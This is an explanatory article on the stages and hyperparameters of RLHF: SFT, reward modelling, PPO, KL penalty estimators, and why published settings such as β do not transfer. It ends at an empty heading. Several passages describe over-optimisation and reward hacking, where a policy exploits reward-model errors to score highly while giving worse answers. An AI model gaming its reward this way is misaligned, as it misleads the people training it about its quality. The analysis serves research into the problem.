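# The complexity and hyperparameter sensitivity of RLHF, and what they mean for academic researchers

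## The stages of RLHF and the settings in each

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. During pretraining, its first large training run, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in documents taken mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). RLHF is part of post-training, which is all the training after pretraining.

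Most people can say which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. RLHF turns these judgements into a training signal. Researchers introduced it in 2017 on agents that played Atari games and applied it to language models in 2019. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the version that most later work starts from. OpenAI then built ChatGPT with the same methods but collected the data slightly differently.

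RLHF trains several models in sequence, each with its own data and settings, and each stage uses the output of the one before it. A research group that wants to study the method or check a published claim about it often has to rebuild the whole sequence. The difficulty depends partly on how many choices this involves and what each one does.

### Why there are stages

Reinforcement learning improves a model by trial and error. The model produces an answer, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat answers that earned a high one. A run can involve a million answers, and each needs a reward, which is more than people can judge. RLHF therefore trains a reward model on a finite set of human comparisons between answers, so that it can score any new text. These comparisons are of little use if every answer is a rambling continuation of the prompt, so supervised fine-tuning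 (SFT) first trains the model to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning comes last, starting from the SFT model and using the reward model's scores.

In the SFT stage, a hired contractor writes a good answer to a prompt such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", an example that OpenAI's researchers wrote to resemble their customers' prompts. Training then raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The loss function (the quantity that training reduces) is the same as in pretraining, though in common practice it counts only the answer's tokens. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. After training, the model answers the career prompt with five ideas and then stops, though the ideas may be dull.

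Even supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest stage, requires a judgement about how long to train. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 epochs, or passes over the data, although the model's predictions of held-out demonstrations started to get worse after one. They continued because reward model scores and human ratings both improved with more epochs, and they chose the final SFT model by its reward model score. By that measure, a group that followed the usual rule of stopping when held-out loss starts to rise would have stopped about fifteen epochs too early.

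### The reward model

For the next stage, the SFT model writes several answers to the career prompt, and a contractor ranks them. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts, with 4 to 9 answers each. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yields 6 to 36 comparisons.

To build the reward model, engineers take the SFT model, remove the last layer, which produces token probabilities, and attach one that outputs a single number. They train it under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests in which the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y*<sub>c</sub> and a rejected answer *y*<sub>r</sub>, the loss is

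$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_\phi$ is the score and $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. Suppose the contractor prefers an answer that proposes talking to a mentor over one that repeats "stay positive" five times. If the reward model scores the two equally, it gives the contractor's choice a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. With the mentor answer two points ahead, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. With it two points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training shifts the parameters so as to shrink the average over all the pairs.

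Adding the same constant to every score leaves this loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0.

The reward model's scores are a rough guide to human preferences. When the InstructGPT team split its contractors into groups, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of a group left out of training 69.6% of the time. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so there was little room to improve. Still, the last stage of RLHF maximises a score that ranks responses differently from the human in more than a quarter of comparisons.

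### Reinforcement learning

In the last stage, the model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. It starts as a copy of the SFT model. The career prompt now has no human answer or ranking attached (InstructGPT used about 31,000 such prompts). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends.

A policy that chased this score alone would go wrong, because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it has seen. Far from there, the policy can find answers that score well and read badly, a failure called over-optimisation. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

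$$R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\,d(x,y),\qquad d(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to answer *y*, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the frozen SFT model. The drift *d* is the difference between their logarithms. Averaged over the policy's answers, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The coefficient β sets how heavily the reward penalizes that drift. With β at 0.05, an answer that is about 22,000 times likelier under the policy than under the SFT model loses half a point of reward. For a 53-token answer, that drift amounts to making each token about 1.2 times likelier.

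RLHF had lowered scores on some public benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues added one more term for the main InstructGPT models. The term raises the probability of ordinary pretraining text, and a coefficient γ sets its weight.

The algorithm that does the maximising is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It works token by token. For each token PPO estimates an advantage, written $A_t$: how much better things turned out after that token than the model expected beforehand. Tokens with a positive advantage should become likelier and tokens with a negative one less likely. Because PPO takes several update steps on the same batch of answers, it also tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The objective is

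$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

with $a_t$ for the token, $s_t$ for the prompt and all the text before that token, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy as it was when it wrote the batch. The clip function cuts off any value outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

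Suppose ε is 0.2 and the word "mentor" had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote its career advice. If the word has a positive advantage, the updates push its probability up until it reaches 0.12. Above that, the objective is flat and the word contributes no more gradient from this batch. If the advantage is negative, the downward push stops at 0.08. This limit applies only in the direction of the intended change, so if a token with a positive advantage has become less likely, PPO still pushes its probability up with the full gradient.

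Clipping and the KL penalty both restrict how far the policy moves, but they measure that movement from different reference points. Clipping compares the policy with its version from a few steps earlier and resets this reference with each batch, so it doesn't limit the total change over thousands of batches. The KL penalty has to limit that change, which it does by always comparing the policy with the SFT model.

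PPO in this form keeps four models at work, which is one reason for its cost.

| Model | Starts as | During PPO | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Copy of the SFT model | Changes | Writes the answers |
| Reference model | Copy of the SFT model | Frozen | Supplies the probabilities from which the KL penalty measures drift |
| Reward model | SFT model with a scoring layer, trained on comparisons | Frozen | Scores each finished answer |
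| Value model (critic) | Copy of the reward model | Changes | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come |

PPO uses a value model because the reward model scores only the complete answer. The value model predicts that final score at every token, which lets PPO credit the word "mentor" separately from the words around it. All four models are derived from the SFT model, so a flaw in the SFT stage affects the policy both directly and through the other models.

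### The settings of one documented pipeline

A hyperparameter is a setting that someone chooses before training, rather than one the model learns. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds a 2020 OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and gives an unusually complete list of the hyperparameters for each stage. The list has four rows each for SFT and the reward model.

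| Setting | SFT | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 1 (116,722 examples) | 1 (92,858 comparisons) |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶, stability constant 10⁻⁵ | The same |
| Learning rate schedule | Cosine | Cosine |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |

The optimiser uses the slope of the loss to update the parameters, and the learning rate sets the size of each update. The schedule lowers the learning rate during the run, here along a cosine curve. Batch size is the number of examples used for each update.

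PPO takes fourteen rows.

| PPO setting | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000,000 | Number of answers the policy writes in the whole run, about 8.6 passes over the prompts |
| Optimiser | AdamW, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶, stability constant 10⁻⁵ | Sets how far each update moves the parameters |
| Schedule | Linear | Lowers the learning rate in a straight line |
| Batch size | 512 | Number of answers the policy writes before each round of updates |
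| β | 0.05 | Price of drifting from the SFT model |
| γ, discount factor | 1.0 | Weight of later rewards against earlier ones; at 1 they count equally |
| λ | 0.95 | How far each advantage estimate relies on the rewards that followed, as opposed to the value model's next prediction |
| Mini-batches | 1 | Number of pieces into which each batch is cut for updating |
| Update iterations | 4 | Number of passes over the same batch of answers |
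| ε, policy clipping | 0.2 | Change in a token's probability beyond which PPO stops pushing |
| Value clipping coefficient | 0.2 | The same kind of limit for the value model's predictions |
| Value function coefficient | 0.1 | Weight of the value model's error in the total loss |
| Value loss clipping | On | Switches the value model's limit on or off |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | Randomness of the policy's answers during training |

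The γ in this table is unrelated to the γ in InstructGPT, which weights pretraining text.

SFT takes about 900 updates and the reward model about 1,450. PPO takes roughly 7,800, with four updates on each of some 1,950 batches, and the policy has to generate new answers for every batch. Trying just two values for each of the fourteen PPO rows, in every combination, would take 16,384 runs, which nobody does. Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate for all three stages and did not search for better ones, whereas OpenAI's original project had searched separately at each stage. Their choice makes the pipeline easier to repeat, but it leaves open how much a search would have improved the results.

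### Choices that the tables leave out

Researchers make many of the choices that shape an RLHF model before any training starts. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, partly to select for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. The instructions asked contractors to infer what the user wanted and to consider truthfulness and possible harm. When these aims conflicted, contractors were to prioritize helpfulness while labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model was therefore trained on labels that reflected different priorities from those used to evaluate the finished model. Another group using the same code but different instructions would train a different reward model.

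Prompt selection matters in a similar way. OpenAI took most of its prompts from people trying out an earlier version of InstructGPT, removed near-duplicates that began with the same long stretch of text, and capped each user at 200 prompts. The mix therefore reflected what these users wanted. Nearly 46% of the customer prompts used for the reward model asked for open-ended writing, and about 11% asked for brainstorming. The first InstructGPT model had no earlier users, so the contractors wrote prompts for it.

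RLHF also depends on implementation details, choices made in code that papers often leave out. Huang and colleagues list 25 points, about data as well as code, and some of them look trivial. For example, training programs fill short texts up to a common length with a padding token, and many programmers reuse the end-of-text token for this. SFT ignores padding when it computes the loss, so with a shared token it also ignores the real end of the answer, and the model never learns to stop. This causes a problem in PPO too, because this pipeline reads the reward model's score at the end-of-text token, and an answer without that token has no defined score.

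In the same paper, unfinished answers receive a fixed reward of −1. Whether that penalises the policy depends on the shift that sets the average score of human-written summaries to 0. If a reward model's scores centred on −5 instead, an unfinished answer would earn more than a typical finished one, and training would encourage the policy not to stop.

Dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, is another example. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a slightly different probability each time, so PPO's ratio no longer starts at 1 and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off in all three stages. InstructGPT's SFT stage used a dropout rate of 0.2 and ran for 16 epochs, while theirs ran for one. The tasks and model sizes differ, so the disagreement doesn't show that either recipe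 is wrong, but a newcomer looking for standard SFT settings would find two credible and quite different answers.

The way comparisons are grouped into updates can also affect the reward model, though a table of learning rates and batch sizes would not show it. When Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all their comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch, because each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs and so contributed to as many separate updates. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same update stopped the overfitting and considerably improved accuracy on held-out comparisons.

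The line between hyperparameters and implementation details is not sharp. Value loss clipping is listed as a setting in the PPO table, while reward whitening, an optional rescaling of the rewards in each batch to a common spread, is listed among the details, although both can be turned on or off. The practical difference is that a researcher can vary a published hyperparameter and measure the effect, but someone has to find an unpublished detail first, usually by reading the original code.

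### Sensitivity and chance

Hyperparameter sensitivity is how much the result changes when a setting moves away from its best value. Even when the settings stay the same, results vary with the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data and the wording of the sampled answers. If learning rate A beats learning rate B in one run each, the cause may therefore be the learning rate or the seed. Huang and colleagues trained each model size with four seeds for this reason.

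Lambert separates this variation between training runs from noise in the evaluation, which affects even a finished model. For Olmo 3, its family of open models, the Allen Institute for AI evaluated 14 reasoning models three times each. Scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, had a standard deviation of 1.48 points between repeats of the same model, compared with 0.22 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A one-point gain from a new setting would therefore be hard to distinguish from noise on GPQA, though it would be substantial on MMLU.

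Repeating the test reduces evaluation noise, but reducing the variation between training runs requires training the model again, which takes far more compute. Developers can also benefit from this variation, since a company may train several times and release the best result. Lambert recommends roughly this approach for a new base model: trying ten learning rates over a wide range, narrowing the range and trying again, then running several seeds on the best few settings. This is sensible for anyone who needs one good model, but it can mislead a researcher who compares methods, because the best of many runs partly reflects luck, and a method given more runs has more chances of a lucky result.

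### The longer sequence in use today

Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers could repeat the reward model and PPO stages by collecting comparisons on the newest policy, training a new reward model, and then training a new policy. Developers have since added other methods, and Lambert now describes post-training as a mixture of SFT, preference training (RLHF and its relatives) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR uses a program to check answers instead of a learned reward model. It suits mathematics and code, but prompts like the career question have no checkable answer and still depend on preferences.

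Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 made RLVR the centre of the recipe. Its training began with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, followed by a long RLVR run. A second round of SFT used about 800,000 samples filtered from that run's output, and a final stage of reinforcement learning combined checkable rewards with preference reward models.

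Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, judged that recipes had changed more in the past year than in the three years before. Many developers now train several specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and merge them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and the specialists supply target probabilities for each token. The company Reflection built its Beam model this way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one expert for agentic work, such as writing software and using tools, and another for alignment. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a single sequence of stages at Meta, with SFT followed by distillation from a larger model and then reinforcement learning against several signals at once. These signals include RLHF, programs that check answers, and measures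 of whether a task succeeded. Meta's team reports that distilling between SFT and reinforcement learning consistently improved the reinforcement learning.

Small models also go through sequences like this. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports distillation from a teacher model, one epoch of direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model), and then short SFT stages alternating with reinforcement learning. The process also averages the parameters of several saved versions of the model at more than one point. Two of the SFT stages come after reinforcement learning has begun. SFT at that point can add targeted knowledge, but it can also pull the model away from the kind of text it had learned to write well, a risk that does not arise in InstructGPT's simpler order, where SFT comes first.

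## What the equations say about which settings matter

The effects of several RLHF settings are mathematically linked, although hyperparameter tables list them as separate choices. The clearest link is between the KL coefficient β and the scale of the reward model's scores. We can see it by working out which policy would exactly maximise the penalised reward, supposing training could find it.

### The best policy for a given β

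Take a single prompt. Let $r(y)$ be the reward model's score for answer *y*, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ its probability under the reference model. RLHF looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_y\pi(y)=1.$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation. A Lagrange multiplier μ enforces the constraint, and setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

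$$r(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\mu=0.$$

Solving for $\log\pi(y)$ leaves $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Exponentiating and normalising then gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a second proof by rewriting the objective as $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. Any other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$.

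The role of the settings is easiest to see in the odds between two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

A constant added to every score cancels in the difference. Multiplying every score and β by the same number also changes nothing, so only the ratio of the scale to β matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) therefore write the objective with the reward divided by one constant and no coefficient on the KL term.

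Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to suggest talking to a mentor and to repeat "stay positive", and the reward model scores the mentor answer one point higher. Under the optimal policy, the odds in favor of the mentor answer are *e*², or about 7 to 1, at β = 0.5, and *e*²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸ to 1, at β = 0.05. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point gap means that about 73% of people would prefer the mentor answer, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. The optimal policy raises those odds to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.05 it almost always gives the mentor answer rather than "stay positive", even though about 27% of people would prefer the latter.

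### Why a published β does not travel

Reward models seldom share a scale. The standard deviation of the scores, averaged across the four seeds that Huang and colleagues ran at each size, was 1.361 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and 1.912 for the 6.9-billion-parameter one. If the two differed only in scale, β = 0.05 with the larger model would have the same effect as β of about 0.036 (0.05 × 1.361/1.912) with the smaller.

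Changing only the seed can alter the spread of a reward model's scores nearly as much as switching between the two model sizes, which altered it by a factor of 1.40. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the spread had a standard deviation of 0.206 between seeds, so a reward model one standard deviation above the average would have a spread 1.36 times that of a model one standard deviation below it. The average score varied much more between seeds (0.9 ± 2.4 for the same model), but this is harmless because a constant shift cancels.

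These spreads are only a rough guide to the effective β because they pool answers to many prompts, while the formula uses only gaps between answers to the same prompt. The larger model also ranked validation pairs slightly more accurately (68.9% against 66.9%), which may justify part of its wider spread. Even so, readers can't tell how strong the penalty was if a paper reports β without the reward model, or at least the spread of its scores.

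Developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes. The target is then the number worth reporting, because rescaling the rewards does not change which policy is best at a given divergence.

Some recipes also periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Each replacement multiplies the optimal policy by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so after *k* rounds the optimum is the one for β/*k*. Ten rounds at β = 0.5 would have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.05. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this equivalence and finds it in experiments for the reward model's score. However, the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a lower β, so it also depends on the path that training takes to the optimum.

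Training may not get near the optimum anyway. If an answer has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model and a reward one point higher than every other answer, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 would favour it by nearly 500 to 1. But the pipeline of Huang and colleagues samples only about nine answers per prompt in the whole run, so PPO would almost certainly never sample that one.

Small values of β can also push training towards the wrong policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that are simply right or wrong. The ideal policy in that setting keeps the reference model's variety among correct answers, but a real network may be unable to represent that policy. Producing one correct answer every time is much easier to learn and earns the full reward. As β shrinks, the penalty for losing variety becomes smaller relative to the reward, and the paper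 predicts collapse onto fewer and fewer answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the pressure to collapse to maximising average reward. In its account, the KL term only opposes this pressure, so β needs careful tuning.

### How far one update moves the policy

The optimum does not depend on the learning rate, batch size, number of passes or clipping range. These settings affect how the policy changes during training, and the effect of each depends on the others.

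AdamW, the optimiser in the documented pipeline, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Each update therefore moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most, whether the rewards are large or small. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ that falls linearly to zero over some 7,800 updates, a parameter that moved in the same direction every time would travel about 0.012. Going from four passes per batch to eight, or halving the batch size while keeping the number of answers fixed, doubles the number of updates and so doubles that distance. Halving the learning rate restores the original distance, but the resulting runs still differ, because smaller batches give noisier gradients and extra passes train the policy on answers that an older version of it wrote.

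The effect of the clipping range ε depends on all of these. At the first update on a batch, the policy is still the one that generated the answers, so every probability ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. This means ε matters only if there is more than one update per batch; with four, for example, it can matter in the last three. Clipping also doesn't cap the size of an update. If the first update raises the probability of "mentor" from 0.10 to 0.15, the ratio is 1.5, past the limit of 1.2. PPO then stops raising the word's probability, but nothing in the clipped objective brings it back to 0.12. A value of ε that works at a low learning rate may therefore take effect too late at a high one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes clipping and KL monitoring as attempts to limit update size in a procedure that still has "multiple moving parts".

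Most PPO code also normalises advantages by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Multiplying both the rewards and β by ten makes every advantage ten times larger, and the division cancels that factor. If only the rewards grow tenfold, the penalty shrinks relative to the reward, and normalisation cannot correct this because the advantages already combine the two.

The otherwise harmless rescaling still affects parts of PPO. The value model's squared error grows a hundredfold, which changes its weight in the total loss. The value clipping range of 0.2 and the fixed reward of −1 for unfinished answers stay the same, although the values have grown. If the code also whitens rewards, it matters whether it does so before or after adding the penalty. Dividing only the reward model's score by its spread changes the effective β with every batch, while dividing the sum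 of score and penalty does not.

Late in training, normalising the advantages amplifies noise. Once the policy has learned most of what it can from the reward model, the remaining advantages are small and largely noise, and dividing by their small standard deviation makes them as large as the normalised advantages from earlier in training. A falling learning rate offsets this, so it is hard to judge the learning-rate schedule and the normalisation separately.

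Dropout can trigger clipping before any learning has happened. Suppose dropout alone changes the probability of "mentor" from 0.10 when the policy writes the answer to 0.13 when the training code recomputes it. The ratio is then 1.3, and if the word has a positive advantage, PPO discards its gradient, just as it would if earlier updates had raised the probability that much. If dropout randomly shifts each token's log-probability by about 0.1, a 53-token answer can also show a drift of around 0.7 in either direction even though the policy hasn't changed.

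### Estimating the KL penalty

The KL divergence between two language models is an average over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it exactly. Training code estimates it from sampled tokens, usually with one of three formulas. The last two columns of the table show the formulas applied to a token with a probability of 0.10 under the reference model.

| Estimator | Formula for one token | Policy gives 0.12 | Policy gives 0.08 |
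|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) | 0.182 | −0.223 |
| k2 | ½ [log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>)]² | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| k3 | π<sub>ref</sub>/π − 1 + log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) | 0.016 | 0.027 |

The estimators k1 and k3 both equal the true KL divergence when averaged over the policy's own samples, while k2 is slightly off. Many programmers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually less noisy.

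The code can use the estimate in two places. The classic PPO pipeline subtracts it from the reward as a plain number, without differentiating it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the value model with the average score of several answers to the same prompt, adds the estimate to the loss, where the software differentiates it directly. The two placements give different gradients, even though they look interchangeable.

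Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain why. Changing the policy's parameters alters the KL divergence in two ways: it changes which answers the policy samples, and it changes the log ratio for each of them. Differentiating the estimate inside the loss captures only the second. For k1, what remains is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

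On average, then, k1 in the loss does not restrain the policy, however large β is, and it adds noise. With k2 the average gradient is correct, although k2 is the only biased estimate of the three. With k3 it is the gradient of the divergence taken in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. That gradient comes entirely from the term π<sub>ref</sub>/π − 1, which averages zero and is there to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any number leaves the average of the estimate unchanged but multiplies the average gradient by that number, so how well a formula estimates the divergence does not indicate how well it restrains the policy.

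Reversing the direction changes the optimum to

$$\pi^*_{\text{rev}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\mu-r(y)},$$

where μ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the two career answers with a one-point gap, β = 0.05 now gives odds of about 40 to 1, where the intended objective gave 5 × 10⁸ to 1. The poor answer keeps about 2.4% of the probability. That agrees with a general bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026): the probability left outside the best answer is at most β times the reference probability of the other answers, divided by the reward gap, which here comes to 2.5%. To put 99% on the mentor answer, β would have to fall to about 0.02 under the reversed divergence, but only to 0.22 under the intended one. Copying a β from one codebase to another can therefore change the strength of the penalty about tenfold, with no change in the number.

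That comparison treats an answer as a single choice, but real answers are sequences of tokens. Most code applies the loss to each token separately, which ignores how an early token affects the drift of later ones. Tang and Munos show that such losses give at best part of the intended gradient. They list TRL and Open Instruct, two widely used open-source libraries, among the projects these problems might affect.

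Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the choices on language models, using mathematics problems with checkable answers instead of a learned reward model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at four values of β from 0.05 to 1, generating new answers for every update.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
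| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Biased; follows the reversed divergence token by token | Stable |

Where k1 in the loss trained stably, the results resembled those with no penalty, as the algebra predicts. Of the two stable choices, k1 in the reward did better. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training subject. For Llama, it averaged 16% on mathematics and 4% outside it. The bias therefore hurt performance on both models, though two models are too few to show which kind of question will suffer more.

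All of this assumes that the current policy generated the answers, which is true only for the first update on each batch. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that after that update, a correct k3 term needs a weight for how much each token's probability has changed, and that GRPO leaves this weight out. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that every sample-based estimator then becomes biased, though k2 is generally less biased than the others. The number of passes over a batch therefore affects the penalty as well as the size of the policy's step. The penalty can still help despite this bias. When Shah and colleagues trained on answers from policies several versions old, using either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss steadied runs that were unstable without a penalty.

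Some code also clips extreme log ratios before averaging them, which adds another threshold to choose. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, treat this choice as a tradeoff between noise and bias. A low threshold makes the estimate less noisy but changes the objective, and more data does not undo that change. Their rule sets the threshold by the share of answers to clip, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts. At 95% confidence and one answer per prompt, the rule clips about 26% of answers in a batch of 512 prompts and about 6.5% in a batch of 8,192. The rule minimises an upper bound on the error, which may be far above the error itself, but it shows why a fixed threshold would not suit every batch size.

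### How one stage's errors reach the next

The reward model learns from answers that earlier models wrote, and the policy then moves away from those answers. Tang and colleagues bound the damage. Let *L* be the reward model's mean squared error on its training distribution, with rewards between 0 and 1. The policy's average reward under the learned model then differs from its true average by at most

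$$C\sqrt{L},\qquad C=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]},$$

where the fraction compares how often a prompt and answer occur under the policy and in the reward model's training data. Suppose a certain kind of answer made up 1% of the training data and the policy now gives it half the time. *C* is then about 5, and a typical error of 0.05 can become an error of 0.25 in the average reward.

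The closed-form optimum divides the reward by β, so a lower β amplifies errors in the reward model. If the reward model overstates the gap between two answers by 0.1, the optimal policy's odds between them are off by a factor of *e*², about 7, at β = 0.05, but by a factor of only 1.2 at β = 0.5. A more accurate reward model allows a lower β, so the best β depends on how the reward-model training turned out.

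Raising β may not be enough if the reward model makes a few enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward errors, whose extremes are relatively common. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives 1,000 points to an answer that the reference model gives one time in a million. If the policy gives that answer 1% of the time, its average score rises by 10 points and its KL divergence by about 0.08. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty is only about 0.004 points. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model stays small, even though nearly all of its gain comes from the reward model's error.

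Training can also be slow with an accurate reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, which is how far apart a reward model scores the answers that the current policy is likely to write. When this variance is low, the objective is nearly flat and learning is slow. The paper's lower bound on training time grows as the variance to the power −1/3, so an eightfold drop in variance doubles the bound. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can rank every pair correctly while giving likely answers nearly equal scores.

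In their experiments on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, a separate high-quality reward model stood in for human judgement and provided the "true" reward. All the reward models were put on a common scale. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for five ordinary reward models. Training with it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training with an ordinary reward model even worked better than training on the true reward directly, but it lost this lead with longer training because the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

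Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so changing the SFT stage can change which reward model is best. Razin and colleagues proved that this can happen and then observed it with four public reward models and several starting policies.

The SFT stage also helps determine which answers reinforcement learning can find. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing an exact film quotation, a checkable task. Qwen2-7B started with about a 3.5% chance of producing it, made no progress for some 40 steps, and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Reinforcement learning was fast after supervised training on the quotation and failed after training against it. A reward that gave partial credit could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never showed, so how much a narrow SFT stage limits learning depends on the reward.

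Tuning the stages one after another can therefore miss the best combination. Suppose SFT model A looks better than B on held-out text. With one reward model, A reaches a final win rate of 60% and B reaches 50%; with another, A reaches 55% and B reaches 70%. A group that settles on A first cannot get above 60%. Razin and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rank reward models without reference to a policy for the same reason. Choosing the SFT model by its reward model score, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, accounts for the reward model but not for the reinforcement learning.

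Researchers can search over β alone, instead of over β and reward scale together, if they rescale each new reward model's scores to a common spread, measured on the SFT model's answers to each prompt. Without that step, switching to a reward model whose scores are spread 1.5 times as wide weakens the penalty by a third relative to the reward, and a change in the result could come from either the new reward model or the weaker penalty.

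### How flat the good region is

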